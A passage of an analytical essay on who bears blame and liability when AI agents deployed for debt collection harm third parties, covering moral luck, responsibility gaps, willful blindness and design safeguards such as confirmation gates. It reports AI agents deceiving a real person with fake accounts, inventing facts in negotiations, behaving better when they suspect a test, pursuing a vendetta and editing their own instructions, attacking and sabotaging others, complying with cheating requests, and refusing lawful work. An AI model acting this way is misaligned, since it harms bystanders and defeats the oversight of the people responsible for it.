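| Giving up the task to pursue a vendetta | Not yet, unless the instructions were combative | More cases like Scott Shambaugh's, with complete logs |

Foreseeability is hardest to judge for deception. No published test has shown a collection agent forging a court notice. But Mythos 5 created fake accounts to deceive a real person, and the agents in Gervais and Nay's negotiations invented budget limits without instructions to lie. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more likely to lie when instructed to. Together, these findings make it foreseeable that an agent under pressure to collect money might mislead a debtor. If a court describes the risk that way, a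 forged notice is an unusually serious example of it.

Deployers differ in their access to this evidence. A bank with its own AI staff can be expected to read what a developer publishes about its model. A three-person collection agency that bought a finished product has a better excuse for not knowing it if the seller said only that the agent follows instructions. The agency would still know, however, that customers can share a name.

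The most useful new evidence would show whether models like Mythos 5.2 still misuse outside resources in only about 1% of scenarios when they don't suspect a test. If they do, a firm that used such a model and wrote down its limits could argue that wrong-means harm was a small risk that it had taken sensible steps to reduce. A small risk can still be foreseeable, like the one the engineer in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* should have recognised. If the improvement disappears when models don't suspect a test, the 25.8% rate recorded for Mythos 5 will have been the better guide to the risk, and the firm will have had that figure since November 2026.

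## Whether the person who delegates is to blame or only owes compensation

A firm can foresee a harm without deserving blame for it, like the careful builder who knows that a large project will injure somebody. So when a court orders the firm in variant 1 to pay the namesake who lost a job, the order doesn't settle whether the firm behaved badly. Liability rules tend to run together three separate things:

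- *Blame*: someone at the firm behaved badly enough to deserve resentment or punishment.
- *Repair*: the firm owes the namesake something for the loss, such as money, an explanation or help in getting the job back.
- *Prevention*: someone must change the agent or switch it off so that it doesn't do the same thing again.

Blame, a duty to repair harm, and a duty to prevent more of it can each exist without the others. A user who orders an agent to ruin J. Lee deserves blame even if the agent fails and there is nothing to repair. Strict liability requires people to repair harm even when they are not to blame for it. A developer that did nothing wrong may still have a duty to prevent the next forgery, because nobody else can retrain the model.

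### Two careful firms and one lost job

Suppose two collection agencies, Ash and Birch, run the same agent on 5,000 accounts each. Both buy the second identity check, which lowers the error rate to 0.02%. Each agency can expect one mistake on average and has about a 37% chance of making none. Ash makes none, but Birch's agent writes to a stranger's employer about somebody else's debt, and the employer fires the stranger.

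It seems unfair to blame Birch more than Ash, since they took the same care. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, traces this reaction to an idea he finds in Kant, that we shouldn't judge people morally for what they can't control. But he thinks we constantly do. In one of his examples, a truck driver runs over a child. If the driver did nothing wrong, he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for it. Had no child run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes, though he would have been just as negligent.

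Birch is like the faultless driver. Two smaller agencies would be like the careless one if they each ran the agent on 500 accounts and skipped the check. The error rate is now 0.2%, so each agency can again expect one mistake and has about a 37% chance of making none. If only one of them causes somebody to lose a job, most people will blame that one much more. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence our judgments roughly follow the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. This resembles Husak's view that punishment should depend on both harm and culpability. Multiplying the two would also leave Birch with no blame, however bad the result, because its fault is zero.

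Nagel leaves the conflict unresolved. Making blame depend on results seems irrational to him, but he finds that people go back to doing it as soon as the argument is over. For deployers, separating blame from compensation removes much of the difficulty. The two careless agencies deserve equal blame because they ran the same risk for the same bad reason, but only the one with a victim owes compensation. Luck still affects what each pays, but that is less troubling than letting it determine how badly each behaved. We already accept that a customer who knocks over a vase must pay for it, while one who nearly does so owes nothing.

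Luck also matters less for larger deployers. A firm that skips the check on 20,000 accounts is almost certain to harm dozens of people, so it can hardly call the harm bad luck, even if which strangers are harmed is a matter of chance.

Birch may owe more than money. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) explains that the faultless driver comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who used "agent-regret" for the distress people feel about bad results they caused without being morally responsible for them. Kiener (2024) goes further and treats the driver as morally answerable for the death despite having done nothing wrong. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond to such accidents without blaming the person who caused them. A company can't feel regret, but Birch could explain to the namesake what happened and write to the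 employer to correct the mistake. A prompt letter might save the namesake's job, which could be worth more to them than a payment two years later.

### The responsibility gap

The faultless driver at least drove the truck. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that when a machine learns from experience, there may be nobody in the driver's position:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
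2. The makers and operators of learning machines can't fully predict or control what those machines do.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.
4. Giving the machines up isn't realistic, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. So society faces a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't fill.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale and that nobody could have predicted this delay.

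Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which weakens the argument. The first premise is plausible for blame but much less plausible for compensation, since employers regularly pay for acts they couldn't control. Matthias accepts that somebody has to bear the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and describes how society spreads it through taxes and insurance. The public could then pay for Birch's mix-up while Birch kept the profit.

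Whether the second premise holds depends on how one describes what the firm controls. Matthias dismisses statistics about how well lifts perform because they don't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. But a firm can measure its agent's error rate and lower it cheaply with the second check. It therefore largely controls how many namesakes get hurt, though not which ones, and that is enough control to blame it if it does nothing.

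Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with no malfunction or confusion in its orders. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not control what it learned. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander could be held responsible, as an officer is for long-range artillery shells that land off target, but this becomes less fair the more freely the aircraft chooses its own targets. It is also hard to see how anyone could punish the aircraft. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to our enemies that somebody can answer for their deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

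The reasoning about the commander applies less strongly to the debt-collection firm. Sparrow concedes that the artillery comparison may be close enough if autonomy means only that people can't always predict what a weapon will do. For Sparrow, a fully autonomous machine must in some way have chosen its own ends, but the firm gave the collection agent its end, which was to recover $4,000. An agent that stops trying to collect the debt and pursues a vendetta comes closer to full autonomy, but the firm still chose to give it J. Lee's file.

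According to this reply, the firm is responsible because it decided to delegate. That makes it the right party to answer for the harm, but not every decision to delegate is blameworthy. An officer who shells an isolated bunker and one who shells a bunker beside a school both know that shells go astray, but the second needs a much better reason to fire. Whether the firm is to blame depends on what it had to gain, whom it put at risk and what precautions it took.

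Someone could also fill the responsibility gap voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility, like making a promise, may be a way to change what one owes, and applies the idea to AI.

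A firm can promise to compensate anyone its agent wrongly pursues, and it then owes the money even if nobody was at fault. But such a promise is a poor basis for blame, because the manager who signs it doesn't behave any worse when the agent later makes a mistake. A company could also pay someone to sign. Victims would then have a named person to hold responsible, but the people who made the decisions would escape criticism. This risk is greatest in large organisations. *Mind the Gap*, by Goetze, lists the dilution of agency in large design teams as one cause of the responsibility gap.

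### Whether releasing an unpredictable machine is wrong in itself

If a firm knows that its agent will sometimes misbehave, perhaps it shouldn't release the agent. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, consider this for self-driving cars under German and American criminal law. They note that a machine's unpredictability seems to imply either that the people behind it are never responsible, because it acted on its own, or that they are responsible for everything it does, because they knew it might cause harm.

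Gless and colleagues argue that operators, a term that covers producers, programmers and owners, can't escape blame just because a robot is hard to control. They give the example of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager can't plead that nobody can control a wild tiger, since that is the reason for keeping the cage shut. But if operators risked punishment however careful they were, robots would soon disappear from the market and the public would lose the benefits. Gless and colleagues would therefore only require operators to use the best available knowledge and technology to make, test and monitor the machine, and to respond at once to reports of harm. Any harm that still occurred would count as a risk society had agreed to accept.

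This argument suits cars better than collection agents. In 2014, 3,377 people died in traffic accidents in Germany, and human failure caused most of the accidents. Pedestrians bear the risk of self-driving cars but may also be safer because of them, whereas the namesake gets no comparable benefit from cheaper debt collection. Gless and colleagues partly allow for this, since they would demand more care with robots of less social value, such as toys. They are also writing about punishment rather than compensation, and a society that accepts a risk because it gains overall can afford to compensate the few people who lose.

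Under German law, a producer who lawfully puts a product on the market can commit a crime later by failing to react to reports that the product is hurting people. If the producer can't explain or fix the malfunctions, Gless and colleagues would require it to withdraw the product. By a similar moral standard, the operator in Shambaugh's case may have done more wrong by leaving the agent running after the post than by starting it. Ash would also have to act once it heard what the same agent had done at Birch, although Ash itself had harmed nobody.

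### What delegation does to honesty

The delegators discussed so far meant well, but people may also delegate because it lets them benefit from misconduct without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first, 597 people watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine.

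| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Through rules | Tell the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through training data | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

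A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think that training data and goals let people cheat without spelling out the lie. That probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Even when participants had to write explicit rules, which left little room for denial, honesty fell by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected. The dial may also have encouraged cheating by presenting profit as an alternative to accuracy. A manager who types "recover $4,000" sees no such choice. A collection product with a slider from "follow the rules" to "maximise recovery" would be closer to the dial.

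Written instructions produced less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for the same task, they reported requesting some cheating in about a quarter of their instructions. They didn't request more cheating from machines than from people. A further experiment taxed earnings at 35% and gave the tax to the Red Cross. People who instructed machines wanted them to declare 82.9% of income, compared with 85.0% for those who instructed humans.

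The machines and the human helpers differed much more in whether they followed these instructions. Across the two tasks, humans complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models complied with about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates may be very different for current agents. Even so, a manager who replaces a clerk with an agent may lose a safeguard. Some clerks would refuse to forge a court notice, and their refusal would protect both J. Lee and the manager.

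### How other people judge the delegator

Juries and the public may not separate blame from compensation. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reports that people judge whether an act was wrong largely by what the person was thinking, while outcomes have more effect on blame and punishment. People might therefore say that the two careless agencies acted equally wrongly but want a heavier penalty for the one that caused somebody to lose a job.

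Kupfer et al. also describe experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people judged harmful side effects on the environment to be intentional, but not helpful ones. A jury might likewise judge the forgery to be intentional on the firm's part, even if the firm only told its agent to get the money and didn't care how.

In *Causal Deviance and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (2003), Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom found that participants blamed a person less for causing an intended harm in an unplanned way than for causing it as planned. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, found that people still see more intention in immoral acts than in morally neutral ones when the goal comes about by accident. Their example is a gunman whose hand slips but whose bullet bounces off a rock and hits the target anyway.

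These findings might help a malicious user whose agent ruined the intended J. Lee through a bizarre chain of events. They are less informative about variant 4, because in that case the agent ruined someone else and the harm the user wanted never happened.

Delegation can also shift blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to another person. When the delegate chose the unfair division, the losers punished the delegate much more than the person who had delegated. The delegate in that experiment was human. Nobody can punish an AI agent, so people might blame the deployer instead, or blame no one.

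### Vague instructions and willful blindness

Criminal law has a rule for people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. The US Supreme Court gave a stricter definition in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case about a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that willful blindness requires both believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

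A manager who types only "recover $4,000" usually meets neither condition. People who delegate leave out details because working them out is the job they are handing over. The boss whose assistant chose FedEx was also vague and did nothing wrong. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues give a court some reason to ask why a manager chose a vague goal when a precise one was available, but their group averages can't show what one manager was thinking.

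A hint is different from a vague instruction. One participant in the die-roll task told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad" (Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025)). The participant was asking for dishonesty in a deniable way. If a collections manager wrote something similar and hoped the agent would forge a notice, a court could find that the manager intended the forgery, without relying on willful blindness.

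The harder case is a manager who doesn't want a forgery but tells the agent, "I don't need to know how you do it." Willful blindness substitutes for knowledge of an existing fact, and no forged notice exists when the agent starts work. The manager is taking a risk about what the agent will do later, which is at most recklessness.

Once the agent is running, the manager can become willfully blind. Suppose three debtors phone to ask about strange court papers, and the manager tells the staff not to open the agent's log. The manager probably now believes that forged notices exist and has deliberately avoided confirming it. If the agent keeps sending them, a court could treat the manager much like one who had read the notices and let them go out.

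## What the doctrines ask of an agent's design

Most of the doctrines give a deployer some reason to limit what its agent can do. The manager who tells staff not to open the agent's log, for example, could have avoided the problem by choosing an agent that can't send anything resembling a court paper. But which precautions help a firm depends on the doctrine. In negligence, a sensible precaution counts in the firm's favor even if it fails. A firm that is liable as an employer, or without fault, gets little credit for good intentions, so it benefits mainly from precautions that work.

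### Reaching the right person

A second identity check has the best support in negligence law, and it would also help a debt collector prove the honest-mistake defence in the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. The check is safest when it runs as ordinary software outside the model. The agent proposes a recipient, and the software blocks the message unless the date of birth or customer number also matches.

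This check would have stopped variant 1. It would cost the firm $10,000, require it to give the system more personal data, and prevent it from contacting real debtors whose files lack a date of birth. The check would also spare the namesake in variant 4, but the agent would then attack the J. Lee whom the user wanted to ruin. To protect the intended victim of a malicious order, the agent has to refuse the order.

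In variant 2 the agent had the right person but its message reached a stranger, so the useful precaution is to limit what the message reveals. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has included a principle of "contextual integrity" since October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that information suitable for a private reply may be out of place in an email or a Slack message. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A collection agent could likewise ask the recipient to confirm their identity before it mentions a debt. This would delay the process by a few days, but the stranger's colleagues would not learn about the debt.

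### Limits on methods, money and access

A written ban didn't protect the bus company from liability in *Limpus*, so a firm that is liable as an employer needs a limit its agent can't ignore. It could make the agent choose from approved letters instead of writing its own, and withhold the addresses of debtors' employers. The approved letters would have prevented the forged notice in variant 3. Without the employer's address, the agent in variant 1 would still have picked the wrong J. Lee, but that person would probably have kept the job. However, an agent limited to six approved letters can't negotiate an unusual payment plan, and that flexibility may be why the firm wanted an agent.

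OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) prohibited hacking and deception unless applicable instructions explicitly authorised them. An instruction to "recover $4,000" authorises neither. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the 2026 edition adds that a model should not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. This would matter if the collection agent asked a second agent to write the court notice. But publishing a rule does not ensure that models follow it. OpenAI had published its rule against unauthorised hacking nine months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

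Limits on spending and access draw on the law of actual authority. Once a principal has stated a limit, an agent can't reasonably believe the principal wants it to go further. The 2025 edition describes a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model agree on before work starts. It can be a record of the allowed tools, the maximum cost and a time after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates to must work within the same scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything.

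A budget might have prevented the Davos sponsorship, but only if it covered promises as well as payments. A limit on Heyneman's credit card would have made no difference. Desai and Riedl's proposal to rely on other companies' APIs also fails to cover promises. They also mention a business owner whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors, whereas Laura Mack's landlord did the opposite.

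### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao would turn several design measures into a legal standard of care for developers. Under this "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent is reasonably safe if its design enforces the conditions of a genuinely shared plan. The standard has four requirements:

- *Constraint verification gates*: before an action that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for approval.
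- *Epistemic transparency*: the agent shows its sources and its uncertainty whenever someone might rely on its advice for an important decision.
- *Runtime grounding*: during a long task, the agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- *Forensic logging*: whoever controls the records keeps a tamper-evident account of instructions, tool calls, permissions and approvals.

Both negligence and agency law support a confirmation gate, because it gives the principal a chance to refuse a step nobody had authorised. It could have stopped variants 1 and 3 if the reviewer was paying attention. It would not have stopped variant 4, since the malicious user would have approved the attack. The requirement is also so broad that the firm might have to approve all 20,000 messages from a collection agent, since each one affects a third party.

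Transparency affects who is to blame when the reviewer gets it wrong. Yao applies this to the lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented cases. If the interface had labelled the citations as unverified, the lawyers would bear most of the blame. If it had presented them as authorities retrieved from a database, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. In the case of the two Lees, a manager who sent a message marked "name match only" would likewise have taken a known risk, while one who relied on the word "verified" would have a good complaint against the developer.

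The principal's duty to supervise and the cases on frolics both support rechecking the agent's goal. Yao suggests periodic renewal of permissions, outside evaluators and a cap on the number of tool calls. These measures might catch an agent that has stopped collecting money and started a vendetta against J. Lee. They are less likely to catch the forged notice, because an agent that forges a notice is still trying to recover $4,000. The check should also use a copy of the instructions that the agent can't alter. Summer Yue's agent had lost an instruction, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could edit its own instructions, so a check against their current instructions might have found nothing wrong.

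Logs help the victim prove a claim and help the firm find out who else received a forged notice, but they don't stop any of the four variants. Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, which would give firms a reason to keep records that may later embarrass them. The logs would also contain a lot of private information about debtors, which could leak as the Indian collection platform's call recordings did.

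OpenAI gives more attention to reversible actions than Yao does. Under the 2025 edition, a model should prefer steps that are easy to undo, make backups and try a dry run before doing anything permanent. When a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it offers to archive them instead. In the Hand formula, this mostly reduces the size of the loss rather than its probability. A firm can't unsend a message about a debt, but it can write only to the supposed debtor and wait two weeks before taking another step. In variant 1, the namesake would then have had time to reply that the debt was someone else's, though the firm would get some of its money two weeks later.

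Some products already contain parts of the standard. In Yao's account from May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code may require approval before an agent edits files, runs commands or makes network requests, and deployers can add rules that allow or deny actions. OpenAI's Codex uses sandboxes, network controls and approval for more powerful operations. Yao observes that these controls address technical risks but may not address legal ones. For example, a user asked to let an agent contact a website can't tell from the request that the agent is about to publish an attack on a named person. OpenClaw runs agents on a schedule and lets them send messages through several apps, so a permissions prompt at setup does little once an agent has been working for weeks.

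Desai and Riedl want agents to explain themselves before they act as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes instead of only reversing them. An explanation could make a confirmation gate much more useful. A manager who reads "I'm writing to this person's employer because two letters went unanswered" has far more to object to than one who reads "Send email?"

### A rule for when to ask

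The Hand formula can also tell a firm which individual actions deserve a question. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is mistaken, *L* is the loss a mistake would cause, *r* is the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *c* is the cost of a review.

Suppose the firm can see how its agent identified each of the 20,000 debtors. The agent matched 4% of them by name alone, and 5% of those matches are wrong. Among the rest, one match in 10,000 is wrong. A mistake costs its victim $1,500 on average, as before, and a review costs $2. The expected loss is therefore $75 for an account matched by name alone and $0.15 for any other. In the table, we assume for now that the reviewer catches every mistake.

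| How the agent identified the debtor | Accounts | Wrong matches expected | Cost of reviewing them all | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name alone | 800 | 40 | $1,600 | $60,000 |
| By name and another detail | 19,200 | About 2 | $38,400 | $2,880 |

The firm should review the 800 accounts and let the agent go ahead with the others. This catches about 95% of the wrong matches and costs $40 for each mistake prevented. Reviewing the remaining accounts too would cost $20,000 for each additional mistake prevented. With these figures, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong match is above about one in 750.

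Selective review is also much cheaper than the $10,000 identity check, and slightly more effective. A firm that could have used it and didn't would find it hard to deny that it was careless.

The calculation depends on knowing which accounts are risky. The firm can identify them by checking whether the file lacks a second matching detail. An agent's own confidence would be a worse guide, because an agent that is highly confident in the wrong J. Lee won't request a review. The reviewer also needs better information than the agent had. If the file contains only a name, a clerk reading the same file won't do any better, so the $2 has to pay for a phone call or a look at the original contract.

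A firm should block methods that are always wrong, such as forging a court notice, rather than let its agent ask a reviewer for permission, since no manager may lawfully approve them. Questions are useful when a fact is uncertain or a decision belongs to a human.

### Too many questions, and gates on paper

An agent with confirmation gates can still be useful if it rarely has to ask. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that confirming every step would often be impractical, but under the rule above, 96% of the accounts go ahead without a question, and the reviews cost an average of eight cents per account. Refusals can make an agent less useful than questions do. J. Lee does owe $4,000, and an agent that won't send a polite, lawful demand because debt collection looks risky has failed at its job. Models in the AgentBoundary tests often had this fault.

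A more serious problem is approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. The 2025 edition of the Spec warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. Yao also thinks users may become habituated to gates, and calls for controlled experiments on whether gates reduce harmful delegation. Neither gives a measured rate for people supervising AI agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Herbosch's point about frequent warnings makes the effect plausible.

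The drop in a reviewer's catch rate could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose a clerk catches 95% of the mistakes when reviewing only the 800 risky accounts, where one in 20 is wrong, but 50% when reviewing all 20,000, where about one in 480 is wrong. The selective review catches 38 mistakes for $1,600, while the full review catches 21 for $40,000. The percentages are invented, but they show how a firm that asks the clerk to review every account can spend far more money and protect fewer people.

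Fatigue also makes it easy to have a gate that provides little actual review. Yao considers the Reasonable Agent standard easy to audit because a court can check whether the gates, displays and logs exist without judging the quality of the agent's output. This helps judges who know little about machine learning, but it is also the standard's main weakness. A firm could install a gate and give one clerk an hour to clear the 800 accounts, or 4.5 seconds each. The gate would appear in the design documents and the log, but the clerk would approve nearly everything.

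The rule for asking doesn't solve this problem, because even a poor review can be worth its price. If the clerk caught only two of the 40 wrong matches, the review would still prevent $3,000 of loss for $1,600, but 38 people would still be harmed. A court should therefore consider how well the gate worked. The log can show how long each approval took, and the firm can plant known mistakes among the cases and count how many the clerk finds. A firm that has never tested its gate this way has weak grounds for calling it a precaution. If the firm were liable without fault, it would have to pay the 38 people anyway and would gain nothing from a gate that didn't work. This is one of the better practical arguments for the third and fourth views, since neither requires a court to decide whether a safeguard is effective.

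Users can also switch gates off. Yao would count a user's choice of an autonomous mode against them if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that lets an agent invent damaging allegations about a third party. This seems right, because the third party never agreed to the autonomous mode. The user's choice may shift the loss between the user and the developer, but it should not take away the third party's claim against both.

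### Whether agents should weigh strangers' interests

An agent could protect J. Lee's namesake by obeying limits someone else has set, or by giving some weight to the namesake's interests itself. OpenAI's current rules contain elements of both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm in the October 2026 edition includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

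The new edition tells the model to ask or state its assumption, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. Cornelißen gives the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. A customer file with two people called J. Lee seems an equally good reason to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases, and the bank example is open to that criticism. A more useful example would show what the agent should do when the details match but the customer has moved house.

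Another change could weaken the protection of strangers. The 2025 edition had a rule on side effects, which no user or deployer could override, that models should prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Mowshowitz reports with regret that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override it, though the AI model Opus judged that the change made no practical difference. The rules that nobody can override now put more emphasis on private information and obeying the law, so they may still cover telling an employer about a stranger's debt.

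Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Character could help most where nobody has thought to write a rule. A model that cares about honesty might refuse to forge a court notice even if its deployer had never mentioned forgery. But character is a harder standard to apply in court. A judge can check whether an agent broke a rule against contacting employers, while a claim that its character was defective would probably lead to a long dispute between experts.

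Agents can also cause harm by acting on their own view of what is good for others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The 2025 edition also barred models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality. A collection agent with broader goals might cancel J. Lee's debt to help Lee, or report the firm to a regulator because it had misread a file. Even an apparently protective motive can lead to damage, as when some of the Hugging Face attackers sabotaged the others.

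Strangers' interests should probably give an agent reasons to stop, ask or choose a gentler method, but not to take extra steps that nobody requested. We expect roughly this of a decent clerk, who would refuse to forge a notice but wouldn't write off the firm's debts on their own initiative. This arrangement also leaves important decisions with people who can be held responsible for them. An agent would sometimes stop when it should have continued. The delay would fall on the firm, but it would usually do less harm than a lost job.

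Desai and Riedl's proposal to train agents in the duty of loyalty needs a similar limit. A loyal agent would be less likely to commit its user to a sponsorship he couldn't afford, so the proposal suits the Davos case. But an agent that always put the firm's interests first could make matters worse for the namesake. A human collector's duty of loyalty doesn't require fraud or harassment, and developers who model an agent's duty on the human one should include that restriction.

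Strangers' interests also affect the rule for when to ask. The expected loss of $75 per account includes the full $1,500 that a wrong match costs its victim. But negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the firm might expect to pay only $20 per mistake in complaints and small settlements. Its expected cost would then be $1 per account, less than the $2 price of a review. An agent designed to keep the firm's costs down would not ask about any of the 800 accounts, and about 40 strangers would bear losses that the firm hadn't counted.
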